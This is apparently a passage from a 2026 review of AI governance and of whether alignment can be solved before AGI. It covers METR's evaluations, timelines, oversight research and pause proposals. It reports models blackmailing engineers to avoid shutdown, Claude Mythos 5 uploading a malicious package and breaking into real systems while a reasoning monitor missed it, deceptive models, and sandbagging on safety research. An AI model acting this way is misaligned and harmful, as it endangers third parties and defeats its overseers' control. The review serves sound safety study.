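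The evaluators also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

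In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. In both risk reports, METR caught weak or understated evidence but did not find a dangerous system that the company had missed. METR has also published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but this could only explain the harm afterwards. There has not yet been a chance to detect anything under the New York and Illinois laws.

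METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing the methods might help a less careful rival. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

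SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same research centre. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models. The lack of independent authority seems the most serious problem. Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn secret, but they report to a regulator that can order a bank to change course, while METR can only publish. Publishing gives METR some power, because a company that expelled its evaluators would attract attention, but perhaps not enough to stop a profitable project. The Illinois audits, at least, will not depend on a company's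 invitation.

### Why one careful company is not enough

A company could also decide to restrain itself. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans examines whether this would work. He assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe products are possible, and that some funders will pay for safe AGI even if it doesn't maximise profit. Even under these favourable assumptions, he concludes that such a company can't minimise the harm from its profit-seeking rivals' unrestricted products.

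A company selling safe AGI has to deter rivals before they develop an unrestricted version, because competing with it afterwards is too expensive. Suppose users would pay $100 a month for an unrestricted AGI and $80 for a safe one, and each costs $10 a month to run. Once a rival has developed the unrestricted product, it will sell at any price above $10, which leaves each user up to $90 a month better off. To match that, the safe company has to give its product away and pay each user $10 a month. With running costs, it loses $20 per user each month, or $24 billion a year for 100 million users. If rivals believed it would do this, they would never develop the unrestricted product, and it would never have to pay. But they can see that the cost is prohibitive, so they go ahead.

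AI companies reason in much the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if the other leading laboratories verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. Gans's result counts against voluntary restraint, but it also supports using law. The careful company fails because it has to compete with the unrestricted product, which a government can ban within its jurisdiction.

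Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, agrees that if one firm holds back a harmful product, another may release a similar one. He proposes that corporations with shareholders all over the world develop AGI under government rules. The host government could block unsafe products, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. To reassure investors and rival countries, it would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. This promise might well make a race between countries less likely, but it would also take away some of the government's strongest means of controlling a company that became too powerful for ordinary regulation.

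### Preparing for failures

All these methods try to stop AI systems or their makers from causing harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think people should also prepare for harm that these methods fail to prevent. They call this resilience and describe it as the most neglected defence. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Because Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend on alignment alone.

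A hospital that keeps offline backups can go on treating patients after a cyberattack, whether the attacker was a criminal, a company or an AI that nobody can identify. Unlike deterrence, this kind of resilience works even if the attacker doesn't care about penalties, and it doesn't require a court to count the AIs involved. Resilience may not stay neglected for long, since the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

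The case for resilience depends partly on having time to adapt. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that organisations adopt complex AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. These organisations had good reason to be cautious, since one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. However, caution in hospitals doesn't slow down an AI company that uses its own models for research, or a criminal who uses AI to break into computers.

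Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed. But breaking into a computer is a fairly well-specified task, so AI may gain some dangerous abilities before it becomes a good scientist.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Kapoor and colleagues concede much of this in their newer position, which calls AI transformative. A harder question for them is whether people could recover from the worst failures. Backups and spare power stations help a society rebuild after an attack, but they are much less useful if an AI system keeps attacking the repair crews.

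### How capable an AI the law can hold

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that rules can slow down even a superintelligence. In his model, an agent makes progress by testing ideas, and only a share *r* of them work. An agent of intelligence *β*, a number between 0 and 1, picks a working idea with probability

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

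If one idea in ten works, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its tests, and one with an intelligence of 0.1 succeeds on 19%. The more intelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. However rare good ideas are, it can't be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1), because each test takes both agents the same amount of time.

Luuk then simulated agents that had to wait for authorisation at some steps. In a purely digital setting, the 0.9 agent's advantage over the 0.1 agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Physical experiments slowed the agents much more. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems may do and know, and making important actions depend on slow physical steps.

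However, the simulated agents always wait for permission. They can't forge a signature or bribe an official. Luuk accepts that an intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. His results show that requiring permission slows down a more intelligent agent more than a less intelligent one, as long as neither can get around the requirement.

Law could probably work reasonably well for AI agents about as capable as people. Overseers can understand most of what such agents do, the agents depend on money and computing power that people can withhold, and the police and courts are much stronger than any single agent. The main difficulty is that there could be many of them, and a million coordinated copies could be harder to restrain than a large criminal organisation.

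Systems that outperform any individual but remain weaker than states resemble large corporations. Law enforcement would probably miss many of their offences, which is tolerable only while no single offence is fatal to society. A system in this group might even be more intelligent than every person alive, because the difficulty of enforcement depends on how much power the system can gather and how well it can hide what it does.

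Courts could not deter a superintelligence that could overpower everyone else combined. Well before AI reached that level, overseers might fail to recognise a harmful plan until it was too late to stop it. Governments could try to keep up by using equally capable AI systems as inspectors and police, but they would need to know that those systems would enforce the law and obey it themselves. Fines could not ensure this if the same systems had to collect them.

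## Could the problem be solved before AGI arrives?

Before a government could rely on AI inspectors and police, someone would have to work out how to make them trustworthy. Many of the people most worried about AI think this is possible but expect the answer to come too late.

### A solution that exists but nobody has found

Yudkowsky, who said he would be relaxed about humanity's chances given 200 years and no penalty for failure, made a similar point in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. His example comes from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used a fairly complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input *x*, before researchers switched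 to max(*x*, 0), which is much simpler and works far better in networks with many layers.

If the missing ideas are that simple, somebody might find one next month. But nobody can schedule such a discovery, and Yudkowsky complains that people will have to make their first critical attempt without the textbook.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, takes the same view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. MIRI also expects AI to pass through the human level quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability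 rises that fast, people will have little time to practise on systems whose mistakes they can survive.

Christiano's rule of thumb, that cleanly stated algorithmic problems are usually solved within about ten years or turn out to be impossible, seems more hopeful but is hard to apply here. Soares and colleagues stated the shutdown problem in 2015, and eleven years later nobody has found either a solution that people can reliably train into a capable network or a proof that none exists. Either the problem is taking longer than the rule predicts or it isn't clean in Christiano's sense. The second seems more likely, because the clean versions are about agents with known goals, and nobody knows how to give a trained network exactly the goals they choose.

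Two researchers at Anthropic drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. In January 2026 Jan Leike published *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. His reasons included the fall in misbehaviour that automated audits were finding in newer models, and the prospect of handing alignment research to AI. Two months earlier his colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger also thought current models were fairly well aligned, but argued that the hard part had not started, because people could still check most of what these models did and developers had not yet trained them very heavily on long real-world tasks, where gaining power might help them succeed.

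They disagree mainly about whether success with present models is evidence about later ones. It is some evidence, since methods that already failed would be even less promising. But if Hubinger is right about where the difficulty lies, methods could produce good results for years before they are tested on the difficult part of the problem.

### How much time is left

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's latest measurement of how fast capabilities are growing. They use "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every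 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach

27 × 2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 270 hours,

or nearly seven working weeks.

This arithmetic is not a forecast, partly because the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His data are little help in predicting how hard the step from 27 hours to 270 will be.

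The starting point is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for METR often having only a few human attempts at a task, and sometimes no successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, changing the 270 hours to about 120 or 620.

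A more important reason is that most work doesn't come with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

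*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that the trend misleads people. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For an 80% success rate, one extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for real research work is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own estimate of 27 hours, published more than two months later, is for a success rate of only 50%. But a better extrapolation is unlikely to close a gap this wide.

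Progress could also be faster than the trend, because AI now speeds up the research that improves it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and the forecasters all now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

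Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. That surprise discredits the old forecast, but it is also a reason for caution about the new one, which they published in a hurry and before they understood why the model had failed. Their biggest single source was METR's report, which had redacted evidence and a wide margin of error. At the low end, a total acceleration of 1.3, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

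Christiano gave his own estimate in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had already joined OpenAI's board when it was recorded, but he spoke as a private citizen. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, debated fellow AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
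| Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same; full automation of work most likely takes until about 2040 |

These people don't represent everyone who works on AI, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a separate section on the many sceptics. Still, even the most sceptical person in the table gives a one in five chance that AI will be better than any human expert within about two years. A bridge with the same chance of collapsing in that time would be closed immediately. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their numbers were not very different, and that civilisation needs a plan either way.

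### How fast alignment is improving

Alignment research has no measure like the time horizon, but it has had at least one clear success. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop older Claude models from behaving this way.

The researchers first tried the obvious approach, writing thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in them. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But this training didn't improve the model's behaviour on separate audits. The researchers warn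 that such training can hide misalignment without removing much of it, because the model then passes the test that would have revealed the problem.

Another set of examples achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broad audit. In these examples, the user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gave thoughtful advice. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

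Kutasov and colleagues think the original model had learned to behave well in conversations but not when using tools on its own. In unfamiliar scenarios, they suggest, it fell back on patterns from the text it was trained on, including much science fiction about sinister machines. This explanation fits their finding that the model behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

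The results show that training can do more than teach a model to pass particular tests, but not how often it does. In December 2026 Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A few methods may generalize well while most don't. A developer who wants to rely on a method has to know whether it generalizes, and so far the only way to find out is to test the model in new contexts.

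OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The tests detected these problems and OpenAI acted on the results at some cost, though the delay was short because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. But the episode also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than an older one from the same company.

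In seven Anthropic test runs, grouped into four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a contractor's mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first disclosed most of this in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at the time considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

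Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. It registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept repeating that it was in a simulation. To test whether that belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

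The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. It believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been sealed off as planned. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case where British government testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and it again took actions nobody had authorised.

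Two oversight failures matter more than the break-ins themselves to the debate over whether the control problem can be solved in time. The audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, because nobody had thought to test an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. When researchers ran a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also judged the systems to be simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

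In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. That is real progress within a few months, but on a failure that people already knew about and could measure, while Hubinger worries about failures they don't know about.

The break-ins also suggest that an AI system can do serious damage before it is good at every job, so parts of the control problem may need to be solved well before AGI arrives.

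### Leaving the research to AI

If people can't finish in time, perhaps AI can. OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan went roughly like this:

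1. People don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it honestly.
2. They can check such a system, because its work is still at a level they understand.
3. They can then run a very large number of copies.
4. The copies work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which does the same for the next.

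The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), studied a small version of the problem. It used a GPT-2-level model to label training examples for GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than its teacher but below its own potential. The method worked badly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment.

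Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the fifth it was promised. The four-year deadline falls in July 2027, in the middle of the period when Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher. Because the attempt stopped after less than a year, it is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable, but better evidence about how much weight to give a company's timetable for solving it.

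The plan continued after the team ended. Christiano hopes, as Patel summarises him, that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. He says that fixing faulty rewards and building better graders should be enough for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might have better odds than any one. If three had a 30% chance each and were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about two in three. But they probably aren't independent, and people would also have to know which one had worked.

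AI already does useful alignment work. Claude wrote the advice examples that Kutasov and colleagues used, then rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without the rewriting and about 1% of the time with it. When Anthropic was looking for further break-ins, a first scan picked 9.2 million transcripts out of 481 million, and Claude read them, which no group of people could have done in a few weeks.

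In both cases people set the goal and could check the result. The objection to the larger plan is that its results are much harder to check. Suppose an AI proposes a training method and reports that misbehaviour has fallen from 22% to 1%. That drop is easy to confirm, but Kutasov and colleagues found that such a rate can fall while the model behaves much the same in other situations. An AI searching for the lowest rate might well choose a method that hides the problem. To judge whether an improvement is real, someone must design a new test or follow an argument about why the method should generalise. METR found AI weak at both, since the models it studied could not design useful tests and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

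These weaknesses may soon disappear, but a capable model might still do poor safety research deliberately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Whatever the cause in that case, an overseer who gets poor research from a capable model has to work out whether it can't do better or won't. If it won't, adding more copies doesn't help. Debate and the other oversight methods were meant for this situation, but in experiments so far they fail too often for anyone to rely on them alone.

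Lifland and colleagues say more bluntly that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that it would be extremely bad to let a misaligned one design its successors. The plan is most useful in a narrow range of capability, where AI can do most of the research but cannot fool the people who check it. Nobody knows how narrow that range is. If capabilities double every few months, AI may pass through it before anyone has reviewed the results.

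A simple model shows what the plan would have to achieve. Suppose a solution and a superintelligence each arrive at random, at average rates of *s* and *a* per year. The chance that the solution comes first is

*s* / (*s* + *a*).

A rate of *a* = 0.4 gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which is Christiano's figure. If a solution takes ten years on average, *s* is 0.1, and the chance that it comes first is 20%. If AI doubles the speed of all research, both rates double and the chance is still 20%. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the chance drops to 11%. AI therefore improves the odds only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. At present it seems likely to speed up capabilities research more, because AI is best at tasks with checkable answers and capabilities research has more of them.

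The model is crude because it treats the two rates as independent, but some alignment problems can only be studied on powerful systems, as the break-ins by Mythos 5 showed. It still shows why people who are pessimistic about *s* have turned their attention to *a*.

### Proposals to gain time

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did tens of thousands of others.

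Critics can fairly object that the statement isn't binding and doesn't define where superintelligence begins. The demand for consensus is a bigger difficulty. If Leike and Hubinger can't agree after working at the same company, a field of thousands may never agree, and a temporary ban would become permanent. The demand is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence on whether people can control very capable systems would come from building them. But people could learn a great deal from systems short of superintelligence, which the statement would leave legal. And anyone who thinks the expected outcome is extinction will accept a strict requirement.

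In September 2026, Amodei made a more modest call for the leading companies to slow down together in a way that each can verify. Anthropic has since cited the break-ins as one reason for "pacing" AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei followed his call with an essay that sets out five things AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has taken by itself.

Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did. If every company takes this position, all of them can be sincere and none will slow down. Anthropic has meanwhile kept releasing stronger models. A slowdown would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can see a data centre and measure its electricity use, but a better training algorithm may fit in a few pages and need no new buildings. People who think the danger is exaggerated object that a slowdown would help China, which would not be part of an agreement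 among American companies.

Christiano argues that competition with China is a reason for companies to pause algorithmic progress *now*, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they race ahead with poor security, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, leaving the companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at nearer 10% than 1%, and much higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives his estimate for pressing ahead at full speed as a 50% chance of disaster.

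This is a better argument for pausing early than most, because companies know how to improve security. A pause can therefore achieve something even if nobody has solved alignment. But it requires the companies to give up their research lead while they improve security, and a rival that doesn't pause keeps getting closer.

The most drastic legislative proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban is useful only if it takes effect before a system becomes superintelligent, so the bill has to specify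 precursor traits, and it's difficult to choose traits that today's models don't have. A ban in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, unless it leads to a treaty.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to the danger described in the forecasts above, but such a ban is hard to define, because lawmakers would have to decide how much of a researcher's job AI may do. If METR is right, AI is already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and much of that help presumably looks like ordinary programming.

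People also disagree about when to pause. One remark in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause uses up political support, and if it ends before the danger is obvious, a second one may be harder to get. But waiting until the danger is obvious risks pausing too late. Christiano's forecast leaves little time to wait, while Erdil's leaves perhaps a decade or more to persuade people, in which case an early pause could waste much of the support for a later one.

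The value of a pause depends on its length and on what people do with it. If a solution takes ten years on average and can come at any moment, a one-year pause has about a 10% chance of producing one, and a ten-year pause about 63%. Yudkowsky's 200 years would make one nearly certain. None of the proposals is for a pause nearly that long, and a one-year pause might achieve very little if alignment researchers also stop work because they no longer have new models to study.
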